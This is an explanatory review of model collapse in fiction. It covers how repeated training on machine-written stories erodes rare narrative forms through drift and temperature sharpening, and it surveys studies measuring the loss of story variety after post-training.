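# Model collapse in fiction: what repeated training on machine-written stories loses, and how much human writing prevents it

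## What is model collapse, and what would it mean for stories?

Model collapse is the worsening of generative AI models over repeated rounds of training on material that earlier models produced. In the best-known paper on the idea, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in Nature, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) argued that the rare parts of the original data vanish first, and that repeated training can eventually remove most of the variety. Fiction depends heavily on rare things, such as an odd way of telling a story, a character readers disagree about, or an ending that settles nothing. If models learn storytelling from stories that other models wrote, such things could become less common while ordinary stories stay as fluent as before. Few researchers have tested repeated training on fiction, so claims about stories rely heavily on inference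 from other kinds of text and from measurements of what a single model writes.

### How a language model learns and writes

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which may be only a piece of a word). In an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model with a toy vocabulary of four words takes in "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. This set of probabilities is called a distribution. Multiplying the probabilities of each successive word in a text gives the probability of the whole text, so the model also defines a distribution over whole texts, in which some stories are fairly likely and a great many are very unlikely.

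Training sets these probabilities. The model predicts each next word in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that it gives the true next word a higher probability. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true word, averaged over the text. This loss measures average surprise. For a single prediction, it is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, if the true word was "all", and about 2.53 if it was "that".

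Average loss is a poor measure of changes in rare kinds of stories. Suppose one story in a thousand has an unusual form, all stories are equally long, and a model's loss rises by 1 on the unusual stories but stays the same on the rest. The average loss over the whole collection rises by 0.001, which would be easy to miss.

A model that has had only this training is a base model. Developers turn it into an assistant, such as a chatbot, by post-training it, first on instructions paired with good responses, then on preferences or other rewards that favour some responses over others.

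A program writes by sampling, which means that it draws the next word at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities before each draw by dividing the scores used to calculate them. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and reduces that of "that" from 0.08 to 0.02. At 0.1, "all" has a probability of 0.95 and "that" almost never appears. Jurafsky and Martin explain that a lower temperature can help because improbable words are so numerous that plain sampling picks one often enough to spoil sentences, although always taking the most likely word makes text generic and repetitive. A rare word doesn't by itself make a story unusual, but an unusual story probably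 depends on several choices that the model rates as unlikely, and a low temperature makes each of them even less likely.

### The loop, unplanned and planned

Text written by a model is called synthetic data, and a story written by a model is a synthetic story. A loop arises when synthetic data is used to train another model, which then writes text for the next training collection. Each cycle of training and writing is one round. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes the training data of a round as a mixture in which a share λ comes from the current model and the remaining 1 − λ from human writing. When λ is 1, all the training data is synthetic. Whatever the share, a low temperature in one round removes rare text from that round's output, so the next model has less of it to learn from.

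Models can end up training on machine-written stories without anyone intending it, because people publish generated fiction and developers later collect it along with other text. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran detection software over the full text of 14,419 self-published genre-fiction books released between January 2023 and March 2026 and sold on Amazon. The software classed more than a quarter of the text as AI-written in 20% of the books, and a smaller amount in another 17.1%. None of the books disclosed whether they contained AI-written text. The books in the first group accounted for only 12.1% of sales, but the share of titles matters more here because someone collecting books as training text has little reason to weight them by sales.

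Readers also generate fiction for themselves. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that more than a third of the chatbot conversations it examined contained fiction, including original stories, roleplay, fanfiction and erotica. This figure doesn't measure how much of that fiction is posted publicly.

Machine-written novels can enter training data through large book collections. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) reports that Meta trained its Llama models on such collections, and that the material developers used included self-published erotica alongside the work of Nobel laureates. One of these collections, Books3, dates from 2020, before the present wave of generated novels. If someone assembled a collection today with as little regard for where the books came from, it would include those novels.

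In a planned loop, a developer deliberately has a model write stories or other text as training material for its successor. Xie and Hu give the usual motive, which is that the supply of unused human text is shrinking. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes a common version, in which a small "student" model trains on the outputs of a larger "teacher" and may later produce training data of its own. Story collections written to teach AI systems good conduct, including Anthropic's, are planned in this sense, but they form a loop only when a model trained on one collection writes the next.

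A developer who commissions synthetic stories can help prevent collapse, because they know which stories are synthetic and can set their share of the training data, choose the temperature and keep the older human stories. Nobody has that control over the web, where machine-written stories aren't labelled. But the web mixes the output of many models with the work of living writers, whereas a planned collection may come from one model and repeat the same patterns.

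### What counts as collapse

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, a model begins to lose information about the tails of the distribution, where the rare material is. In late collapse, it converges on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original and often has far less variety. Their language experiment used encyclopedia text, but in fiction, early collapse would remove the one story in a thousand that takes an unusual form, while the other 999 would look normal. In late collapse, requests for a ghost story and for a comedy would produce much the same story.

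Other authors define model collapse differently. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, which they group into three families.

| Family | A model has collapsed when… | For a model of fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Rising error on real data | error rises catastrophically; or rises at all; or grows without limit over the rounds | it predicts human stories less well |
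| Deformed distribution | variety shrinks towards nothing; or whole kinds of output vanish or blur together; or rare output vanishes; or output appears that the real data would never contain | unusual stories go missing, or new nonsense turns up |
| Falling value of data | extra training data stop helping at the usual rate | a bigger story collection improves it less than it should |

The same result can count as collapse under one of these definitions but not under another. Schaeffer and colleagues describe one such case. Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator over several rounds on data that included synthetic pictures. Its error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same figure as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error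 had stopped rising.

A growing error also does not show that the tails have gone. The Nature paper includes a toy case in which one fits a bell curve to a sample, draws a new sample of the same size from the fitted curve, fits again, and so on. The curve narrows to a point while its expected distance from the original grows without limit. The tails do disappear, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the centre of the curve drifts at random, not because of that loss.

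*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* offers another definition, under which a model has collapsed if its error is significantly larger than that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, a model could improve in every round and still count as collapsed if human text would have improved it much more.

The sense of "model collapse" that matters most for fiction is the disappearance of rare output. "Tail loss" is a better name for this because it doesn't imply a general breakdown. Whether a general breakdown would happen is disputed. Schaeffer and colleagues think the most widely predicted catastrophes are easy to avoid, but they regard losing rare output as a real threat.

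Mode collapse is a separate phenomenon from model collapse, despite the similar name. A mode is a peak in a distribution, or a common kind of output, and mode collapse is a single model's concentration on a few such kinds. It doesn't require retraining on synthetic text. Some authors, however, use "mode collapse" for one of the eight senses of model collapse, the loss of whole kinds of output. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), which examines mode collapse in generated verse, particularly in rarer poetic forms, summarizes earlier findings that common post-training methods make models better at solving problems but reduce the diversity across their outputs. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four successive versions of one model, from the base model through three stages of post-training, continue the same human stories. The continuations became more uniform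 as post-training went on. Nobody fed them back into training, so repeated training on model output cannot explain the result.

The two phenomena combine when a model with mode collapse writes the training stories. The next model then starts with stories that already contain little rare material, before retraining has any effect of its own.

### What a tail is in fiction

Whether a story counts as rare depends on which feature is measured, such as its form, characters or ending. A rare form might be a story told entirely through the minutes of an allotment committee, in which a marriage breaks down under "any other business". A morally divided character might be a nurse who steals morphine from a dying patient to keep her brother off the street, but sits up with that same patient every night. Readers will disagree about whether to condemn or defend her, with good grounds on both sides. An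 unresolved ending might stop just before a man opens the letter that would reveal whether his father had informed on the neighbours.

Some of these features are rarer than others. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,272 human short stories, taken from a large collection of books, with stories that five language models wrote from matching prompts. The narrator addressed the reader directly in 28% of the human stories and 7% of the AI ones. Protagonists were morally ambivalent in 59% of the human stories and 38% of the AI ones. By this count, moral ambivalence is common in published fiction rather than a tail feature. A particular kind of divided character, or a divided character in a story with an unusual form, can still be rare.

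For that reason, *StoryScope*'s measure of whole stories is perhaps more useful. Russell and colleagues described each story by 304 narrative features and called it rare if it lay far from its 25 nearest neighbours. The rarest tenth of the corpus included 24.7% of the human stories and 7.1% of the AI stories. A language model assigned the features, though its answers agreed well with human checks. The AI stories also came from a single round of generation, so the gap cannot show what several rounds of training on machine-written stories would do.

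A rare story isn't necessarily a good one, since garbled stories are rare too. In the Nature experiment, later models accumulated errors and produced improbable passages that the original model would never have written. The same could in principle happen to a collection of stories, with garbled stories replacing unusual ones, such as a story told as committee minutes.

### Variety within a story, variety across stories, and average quality

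Variety within a story is how much the story changes in subject, feeling or style as it goes along. Variety across stories is how much the stories in a collection differ from one another. Average quality is how good the stories are, on average, when readers judge each one separately. A change in one of these is weak evidence of a change in the other two.

Researchers knew this well before the current models. *Content Planning for Neural Story Generation with Aristotelian Rescoring* (2020) counted repeated three-word sequences within each story and between stories. According to the paper, if individual stories look fine but repetition between them is high, the model has learned to produce only very similar stories, even from diverse prompts.

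Quality and variety across stories can move in opposite directions. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories, some with the option of taking ideas from the language model GPT-4, and had 600 others rate the results. Writers who could request up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than writers without AI, and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which here meant roughly how publishable the story was. But their stories were also more alike, by 8.9% of the range of similarity scores among the unaided stories. The experiment tested people writing with a model's help, so it does not show how retraining a model affects quality or variety.

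Variety within a story can also grow. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports an experiment in which stories averaged 3.45 genres when people wrote alone and 4.07 in the group that left most of the creative work to an AI model. That group's stories also drew less on personal experience and more on popular genres such as fantasy and crime. A collection can still lack variety if every story in it blends the same four genres.

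Early collapse would reduce variety across stories, but detecting the loss would take a large sample. If a model still writes a particular form in one story out of a thousand, a random sample of 100 stories will miss it about 90% of the time. The sample would need about 3,000 stories to reduce that chance to 5%.

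## How does training on generated stories erase the rare ones?

A random sample of stories can easily miss a rare form. Under replacement, where each round trains only on the newest synthetic text, the next model never sees a form that the sample missed. This loss comes from drift, random change in how common a kind of story is, and a larger collection of stories slows it. Sharpening, the systematic over-production of typical text, can also make rare forms rarer in every round, no matter how many stories the model writes.

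### Drift

In the simplest account, a collection of stories is an urn of balls, with one colour for each narrative form. To make the next collection, someone draws a ball, adds a new ball of the same colour to a second urn, puts the first ball back, and repeats this n times. This process represents a model that perfectly reproduces each form's share of its training stories and writes n stories independently.

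If a form appears in a share p of the stories, each new story lacks it with probability 1 − p, and all n new stories lack it with probability (1 − p)^n. With n = 12,000, a form found in one story in 1,000 has about a six-in-a-million chance of vanishing in one round. A form found in only one of the 12,000 stories has about a 37% chance. Once a form vanishes, its share is zero, so no later draw can bring it back.

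Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, applies the same formula to words in a body of text and points out that the process is not biased against rare forms. On average, a form's share stays the same from one round to the next. Chance raises it in some runs and lowers it in others, but a form whose share reaches zero stays there. Population geneticists call this the Wright–Fisher process and use it to describe how gene variants disappear from small populations.

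Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how the losses add up. They proved that a form with c copies in the original collection is still present after k rounds with probability at least 1 − exp(−c/k), so the time it takes to lose a form grows roughly in proportion to its starting count. A sharper version of the bound replaces 1/k with a number g, which equals 1 after one round and becomes 1 − exp(−g) with each further round. For a collection of 12,000 stories, the sharper version gives approximately these chances that a form survives:

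| Stories with the form at the start | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 12 | over 99.9% | 87% | 21% |
| 120 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 90% |

Overall variety falls much more slowly. One measure of it is the chance that two stories picked at random have different forms. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* that drift multiplies this chance by 1 − 1/n per round, on average, where n is the number of stories in the new collection. Two random picks from that collection are the same story with probability 1/n, in which case their forms cannot differ. Otherwise, their forms are two independent draws from the old collection's proportions, so they differ as often as those of two picks from the old collection did.

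With 12,000 stories, ten rounds of drift remove less than 0.1% of this variety, and halving it takes about 8,300 rounds. Drift eventually leaves only one form. Seddik and colleagues proved that, for n stories, this takes on average at least on the order of n rounds and at most on the order of n², and in their simulations it took close to n. The chance that a particular form is the last one left equals its starting share, so the survivor is probably a common one.

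Drift erases rare forms long before round 8,300, which no developer will reach, and this measure of variety hardly registers the loss. Suppose that 1,000 of the 12,000 stories each have a form that no other story shares. One round erases about 368 of those forms on average, while the measure falls by one part in 12,000. The time of the first loss is perhaps a better warning sign than the time of the last. *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes* (2025) gives a formula for when the first of many types disappears, and in a simple self-training experiment, collapse began at about the predicted time.

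The relevant n may also be smaller than the number of stories in the collection. In the model that Seddik and colleagues analyse, the learner estimates the next word separately for each context, so n is the number of examples per context. If a developer spreads 12,000 stories evenly over 200 prompts, each prompt has only 60, and a learner that treated every prompt separately would lose half the variety within each prompt in about 41 rounds. A neural network shares what it learns across prompts, so it presumably loses variety more slowly.

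The urn model also assumes that the draws in each round are independent of earlier ones. *Break Step* (2026) examines self-training runs that reused the same random numbers in every round. The same words kept being drawn, training made them more probable, and the variety of wording fell quickly. With fresh random numbers, all seven models that had lost variety in this way kept it. Of the eight models tested, five drifted slowly under these conditions and three became incoherent within three rounds, although a count of distinct four-word sequences did not show the incoherence. A rapid loss of variety can therefore be an artifact of the sampling setup, and researchers need to rule this out before attributing the loss to recursion itself.

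### Sharpening

Suppose that 90% of a model's stories have a conventional form and 10% an unusual one, and that temperature acts directly on these shares. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 raises each share to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43, and then rescales them to add up to 1. The power turns 0.9 into 0.860 and 0.1 into 0.037, so after rescaling, the unusual form makes up about 4.2% of stories. If the next model learns the new shares exactly and also writes at 0.7, the unusual form falls to 1.1%. A third round leaves it at 0.165%, or about one story in 600.

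In a collection of 12,000 stories, the number in the unusual form would fall from 1,200 to about 20 in three rounds. The fourth round would leave about one, and the fifth would probably leave none. Drift alone would typically change the form's share by only about 0.6 percentage points over five rounds. The form would shrink by a larger factor every round because each one raises the odds against it to the power 1.43. Those odds start at 9 to 1 and grow to about 23 to 1, 89 to 1 and 605 to 1 over the first three rounds.

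The retention factor, s, is the fraction of a rare form's share that survives one round of generation. In this example s is 0.42 in the first round, 0.27 in the second and 0.15 in the third. Under drift alone s averages 1, so there is no systematic loss, and s exceeds 1 for any form the model over-produces. If s stayed constant, a form with share p would have an expected share of p × s^k after k rounds. Twelve stories of a rare form would fall, on average, to about four after ten rounds at s = 0.9, and to fewer than one after four rounds at s = 0.5.

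The value of s depends on how common a form's competitors are as well as how rare the form is, because temperature changes the forms' shares relative to one another. Suppose a form has a share of one in 1,000 and the temperature is 0.7. If a single conventional form makes up everything else, s is about 0.05. If ten equally common forms make up the rest, s is about 0.14. If the collection consists of 1,000 forms with equal shares, temperature changes nothing and s is 1. A rare form therefore loses more of its share when one kind of story dominates the collection, even before any retraining.

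This arithmetic is an illustration, since temperature acts on one word at a time and not on whole plots. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that lowering the temperature word by word does not give the same distribution as raising the probabilities of whole texts to a power. For example, 40% of stories might open with "Minutes" and all continue the same way, while 60% open with "Once" and split evenly among ten continuations. At a temperature of 0.7, word-by-word sampling reduces the share of the "Minutes" story to 36%. Applying the equivalent power to whole texts increases it to 60%, because that story is much more probable than any one of its ten rivals. A separate paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), shows that the two procedures can give almost entirely different texts, even when the texts are only two tokens long.

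How much a form loses probably depends on how many unlikely choices it requires. A story told as committee minutes may need only one, at the start, after which the reader expects apologies for absence and matters arising. An ending that settles nothing may need several, one at each point where an explanation would be likely. If a form requires three independent choices, each with a 10% probability, its share is one in 1,000 at a temperature of 1 and about seven in 100,000 at 0.7, so s is 0.07 in the first round. This argument rests on reasoning about how stories work, and real choices in a story are seldom independent.

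Experiments on ordinary text show that temperature matters a great deal. *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (2026) reports on a small language model trained repeatedly on a pool of text to which it kept adding its own output. Loss on held-out text rose by 0.0087 per round at a temperature of 0.7, but by only about 0.0001 at a temperature of 1, roughly ninety times more slowly. Only the temperature differed between the two conditions, though average loss is a poor measure of what happens to rare forms in particular.

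*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) compares ways of choosing words when two language models train only on the previous round's output. The models deteriorated fastest when they always took the most likely word or used beam search, which keeps several of the most likely continuations and discards the rest. Sampling at a temperature of 0.9 gave the most repetitive text by the end, with diversity down by 70% in both models. In the 90/10 example, nine rounds at that temperature would reduce the rarer form from 10% to 0.34%. Sampling at a temperature of 1 had contrasting effects on the two models, so avoiding a low temperature does not guarantee stability.

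Shumailov and colleagues name finite sampling as the main cause of model collapse, and their mathematics concerns the drift it causes. But in their language experiment, the best known on the subject, they generated text with a five-way beam search, which sharpens strongly by favoring text the model already rates as probable. Later models wrote more text that the original model rated as highly probable, and sharpening would produce that result even with an unlimited sample. The experiment therefore shows what the whole procedure did to a small model, but not how much of the damage came from drift.

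Like temperature, post-training can cause sharpening by making a model's stories more uniform. A developer can also cause it by keeping only the highest-scoring stories.

### Cut tails and the limits of a larger collection

In most real collections, a few kinds of item are common and many are rare. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) assume in *A Tale of Tails* that the i-th most common item has a share proportional to i^(−β), a pattern called Zipf's law, which linguists know from word frequencies. A model trained on T₀ examples then effectively learns only the k most common items, where k is about T₀^(1/β). If β is 1.5 and T₀ is 12,000, k is about 520, ignoring a constant factor. Ten times as many stories would raise k to only about 2,400.

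Some sampling settings cut off the tail on purpose. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps only the most likely next words, adding them in order until their probabilities reach a chosen total. A low temperature keeps rare items but makes them rarer, because it divides the exponent β by the temperature. At a temperature of 0.7, an exponent of 1.5 becomes 2.14, and the item ranked 100th goes from one thousandth as common as the first to about one nineteen-thousandth.

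The main consequence is that adding synthetic text eventually stops helping. In the simplest model that Dohmatob and colleagues study, a learner handles an item correctly only if the item appeared in its training data, so its error is the probability that a new real item was absent from that data. More synthetic examples reduce this error until there are about k^β of them, after which it stays level. A developer could generate a million stories with a model that can produce 520 forms, and the next model would still learn at most 520. Each further round adds another error term of about the same size, so in this theory the damage from finite samples grows in proportion to the number of rounds, much more slowly than the accelerating loss in the temperature example.

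Dohmatob and colleagues tested the predictions by fine-tuning the language model Llama 2 on encyclopedia text and training a smaller network to find greatest common divisors. In both cases, extra data helped less when a model had written it. The smaller network also failed to learn some divisors that an identical network learned from clean data. Narrative forms may not follow Zipf's law, so the figure of 520 is only an example, but any collection with a long tail should show a similar levelling off.

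### Errors that the model adds

A model can lose a form even if it has unlimited stories to learn from and writes at a temperature of 1. Shumailov and colleagues describe two ways this happens. The network may be unable to represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks, or training may fail to find a good fit that the network could represent. A network that never learned to sustain a story in committee minutes might instead write an ordinary narrative with a date and a list of attendees at the top, and a model trained on its output would learn that instead of the original form.

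Errors that always go in the same direction do more harm than random errors. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) treats repeated training as a random walk, in which each round moves the model's estimate a step away from the previous one. Larger samples make the steps shorter. If the estimation is unbiased, the steps go in different directions and partly cancel, but bias makes them accumulate in one direction.

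One example concerns the centre of a bell curve whose spread is 1. With n samples per round, the typical random error after T rounds is √(T/n). In the biased version, every round also adds 1/√n in the same direction, for a total shift of T/√n. With 12,000 samples per round, 100 rounds give a typical random error of 0.09 and a biased shift of 0.91, ten times as much.

Xu and colleagues also found how quickly the sample must grow to keep the estimate near the truth indefinitely. Its size must grow slightly faster than the round number t if there is no bias, but faster than t² with the bias. By round 100, the biased case requires a sample more than 10,000 times the size of the first.

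The same logic suggests that a slight but constant preference for endings where the characters reconcile could matter more, after many rounds, than larger random swings. Temperature is a worse case than the one Xu and colleagues analyse. The bias in their example shrinks as the sample grows, but a temperature of 0.7 distorts the shares by the same amount in 100 stories as in a million, so using larger collections in successive rounds would not correct it.

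### Where the urn picture fails

A neural network can combine things it learned separately, whereas an urn can only yield colours it already contains. A model trained on both committee minutes and stories about failing marriages might write a failing marriage as committee minutes without ever having seen an example. Retraining also commonly starts from a model already trained on a lot of human text, as it did in the experiment by Shumailov and colleagues. A form missing from the latest story collection would be lost for good in the urn, but a real model may still be able to produce it. However, the elements that form needs could themselves fade over further rounds.

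Generalising can also make text blander. Riis trained a very simple model on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, then repeatedly retrained it on its own output for ten rounds of about 120,000 words each. The model predicts each word from the previous two, or from a shorter context if that pair no longer occurs in its training text. As rare pairs vanished, it used the shorter context more often, and its prose became more generic. Modern language models don't use this rule, and Riis presents the experiment as an illustration, but it shows how text can keep most of its vocabulary while losing the longer sequences that made it distinctive.

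Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, measured how far small trained networks depart from the urn. The networks that generated sequences gave some probability to items absent from their training data. They lost variety more slowly than drift predicts, but they also kept producing items that the real data never contained. An image network instead concentrated on its most common outputs. It began with thirty kinds of handwritten digit (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses), and after fifteen rounds it drew only one blurred shape. Gilestro could imitate each behaviour by adding one adjustment to the urn, either a small chance of switching to an unseen item or a temperature. This suggests the urn is a reasonable starting point, but these networks are too small and their data too artificial to show which behaviour a large model tends towards when it writes fiction.

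Counting the forms that survive can also be misleading. Gilestro notes that a network which spreads its probability widely may retain every kind of item but in badly wrong proportions. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, found that a category can also keep its numbers while its contents change. They repeatedly retrained an image model on pictures of clothing and accessories, randomly distorting the synthetic examples between rounds. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The distortion had altered other items enough that the classifier labelled them as bags. In a story collection, the share of stories told in letters could hold steady while the letters turned into ordinary narration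 with a greeting at the top.

To deal with the urn's limits, Zhang and colleagues calculated exactly how chance affects the number of rare examples in each training set, and separately measured how a model responds to a given number. From single rounds of training, they predicted how likely a model was to lose most of the typical rare examples within six rounds. For nine of ten small models, the average error was between 2.6 and 5.7 percentage points. For the tenth, whose behaviour changed from round to round, it was 16.4 points. A similar forecast for fiction would need the retention factor at several different starting shares, because a single value can mislead. In the temperature example, assuming that s stays at its first-round value of 0.42 gives a forecast that 0.7% of stories will have the unusual form after three rounds, more than four times the true figure.

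## How much variety is lost before any model is retrained?

The forecasts so far begin with a collection that contains all its rare forms. If a model with mode collapse writes the first collection, many of those forms may be missing from the start. Several studies measure how little a single model's stories vary, without any retraining.

### One model at four stages of training

Li and colleagues took the most detailed measurements. They used OLMo 32B, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes versions from several stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first trains the base model on good responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains it on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. Finally, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards it for answers that a program can verify, such as solutions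 to mathematics problems.

The human stories were 3,023 published in *The New Yorker* between 1945 and 2019, 230 that recruited writers wrote from prompts in workshops, and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. Li and colleagues cut off each story at four points, between 40% and 90% of the way through. From each point, every version of the model wrote five continuations, and the researchers compared these with the author's own text on three measures.

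The first measure is how unevenly a story moves between topics. A program represents the meaning of each sentence as a point in space, and the distance between consecutive points is the size of the topic jump. Unevenness is the standard deviation of these distances divided by their mean. A story that stays in a kitchen for six sentences and then skips ten years scores higher than one that moves on by a similar amount each time.

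For emotion, a classifier gives each sentence one label. Li and colleagues count anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust as conflict, and also track surprise and curiosity together, and neutral sentences. For style, another program represents how each sentence is written, largely independently of its content, and the measure is how widely the continuations differ from one another. The results for *The New Yorker* were as follows:

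| | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic jumps | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Conflict (share of sentences) | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Neutral | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| Style variance across stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

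By the last stage, the sizes of topic jumps were 22% less uneven than in the human text, though the jumps were slightly larger on average. When Li and colleagues shuffled the sentences within each continuation, unevenness fell by 0.023 in the human text but by only 0.005 in the final model's. Sentence order therefore contributed much more to unevenness in the human text than in the model's.

The final model's characters argue and wonder less than those in the human text, but some emotions became more common. Sentences expressing sadness and loss rose from 8.6% of the human text to 10.9% of the final model's, and fear and nervousness rose too. The classifier makes many mistakes, but a simulation suggested that these make the measured gap between human and model text smaller than the real one.

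The size of the style effect is less certain. The base model averaged only 12 sentences per continuation, against 56 for the human authors, and an average over fewer sentences is noisier. When Li and colleagues used eight sentences from every continuation, the base model's variance fell from six times the human level to 2.5 times, and the final model's fell to 0.29 times. With simple counts, such as how often commas appear, the final model's figure was 0.73 times the human level. All three methods show less variety in the final model's continuations than in the human ones.

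### Convergence, and the comparison with editing

The final model also wrote in much the same way whatever it was continuing. Conflict, surprise and curiosity together differed by 17.8 percentage points between the most and least charged human sources, but by only 3.3 points between the model's continuations of them. The human sources were up to 0.61 apart on a scale of stylistic distance, and the model's continuations at most 0.01. *The New Yorker* lost the most because it started farthest from the model's usual manner. Its share of emotionally charged sentences fell by about 20 points, compared with 6 or 7 for the other two sources. These results suggest that if a developer tried to keep a synthetic collection varied by starting each story from a different human opening, much of the variety would disappear once the model took over.

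Flattening could also be a form of professional editing, since an editor might cut excess emotion, smooth out erratic jumps and make the style consistent. Li and colleagues reply that post-training overshoots, leaving the emotions farther from human levels than the base model's were. Their figures only partly support this. The gap for neutral sentences grew slightly, from 15.5 to 16.4 points, but the gap for conflict shrank from about 27 points to 12. Their stronger reply is that professional editors worked on the stories in *The New Yorker*, and the final model departs from those stories most.

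Li and colleagues did not ask readers whether the continuations felt flatter, and they make no claim about quality. They also tested only continuations of human openings, which set the tone and subject, so stories a model writes from scratch may vary even less.

### The lighthouse keeper

When a prompt gives almost no direction, the repetition is obvious without any special measure. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) used five variants of the prompt "Write a story" to collect 20,000 stories from four small current models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. The words are the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the setting "lighthouse", and the occupations keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories, and 56% of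 those by Anthropic's model were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

Human writers seldom use these words. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in a collection of contemporary novels. Hamilton and Mimno also counted these words in 272,600 amateur stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories from one another's prompts. Their counts imply that at most 1.4% of those stories contain any of the 11 words.

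Hamilton and Mimno searched the public training data of OLMo 3 for the source of the pattern. The words were rare in the web text used to train the base model. In the post-training data, 3,053 of the 78,958 stories contained at least one of them. The share was 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% among the preferred responses in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Stories with these words were a minority in every dataset, so frequency alone cannot explain why the pattern dominates the output.

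Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, leaving the lighthouse stories. They did not test this. They also counted only the preferred response in each DPO pair. If the rejected responses mention lighthouses just as often, preference training did not directly push the model towards them. The training stories are also not directly comparable with the output, because many of them answer specific requests, often for fan fiction, whereas "Write a story" is open-ended.

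*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) found a similar pattern in names, using a larger sample of 44,782 stories. Twenty models wrote them in four languages, building each story around five given images or words. When a model chose names freely, its most common name accounted for more than a fifth of its named characters on average. In the French stories, 16.6% of characters were called Leo, compared with 0.7% of French births.

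### Ten models and the writers of Reddit

Names and settings could repeat while plots vary. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) tested plots directly in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, using 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts. For each prompt, they took two human stories of 200 to 300 words, both popular with readers, and two stories from each of ten models. Each comparison determined which of two candidate stories was closer to a reference story in theme, events and outcome, disregarding style, names and setting.

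People judged 100 of these comparisons. In 28 of them, one model had written the reference, and the judges chose between a story by a different model and one by a human. They chose the model's story 91% of the time. For the remaining comparisons, more than 53,000, Thennal D K and Hatzel used an automated method that agreed with the human judges 82% of the time.

The main measure is self-similarity, which is how often the closer candidate came from the same source as the reference. It would be 50% if the source made no difference. It was between 80% and 90% for most models but 30.8% for humans, so a person's story was usually closer to a model's story than to another person's.

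Averages can produce this result. If stories were points scattered around a centre, the squared distance between two random points would be, on average, twice that from a point to the centre. A model that always wrote near the centre would be fairly close to every human story but have none of their spread. Thennal D K and Hatzel interpret the strongest models' results in this way. When the comparisons included only humans and those models, human self-similarity fell to 6.8%. When they included humans and small OLMo models instead, it was 50%, because the OLMo stories were unlike the human ones.

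Earlier studies also found signs of reduced variety. Thennal D K and Hatzel discuss a 2025 study by Weijia Xu and colleagues, which found that models repeat particular plot elements across alternative continuations of a story. Padmakumar and He reported in 2024 that people who wrote essays with an early instruction-trained model produced less varied content, much as Doshi and Hauser found for short stories. But Thennal D K and Hatzel also cite two 2025 papers, by Shypula and colleagues and by Padmakumar and colleagues, in which post-training increased semantic diversity or the novelty of word sequences. Later work found that the novelty of word sequences matches expert judgments of creativity poorly, so it is weak evidence here.

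### Remedies that failed

Thennal D K and Hatzel tried several common ways to get more varied stories. They showed each model every story the models had already written for a prompt and asked for one as different as possible. This lowered self-similarity, but the models' stories stayed much closer to one another than to human ones. Letting a model reason before writing raised self-similarity in one model family and lowered it in another.

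Changing the cut-off in top-p sampling had no consistent effect. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 reduced self-similarity from 99.2% to 76.9% in the SFT version of a small OLMo model, but barely changed it in the DPO and reinforcement learning versions.

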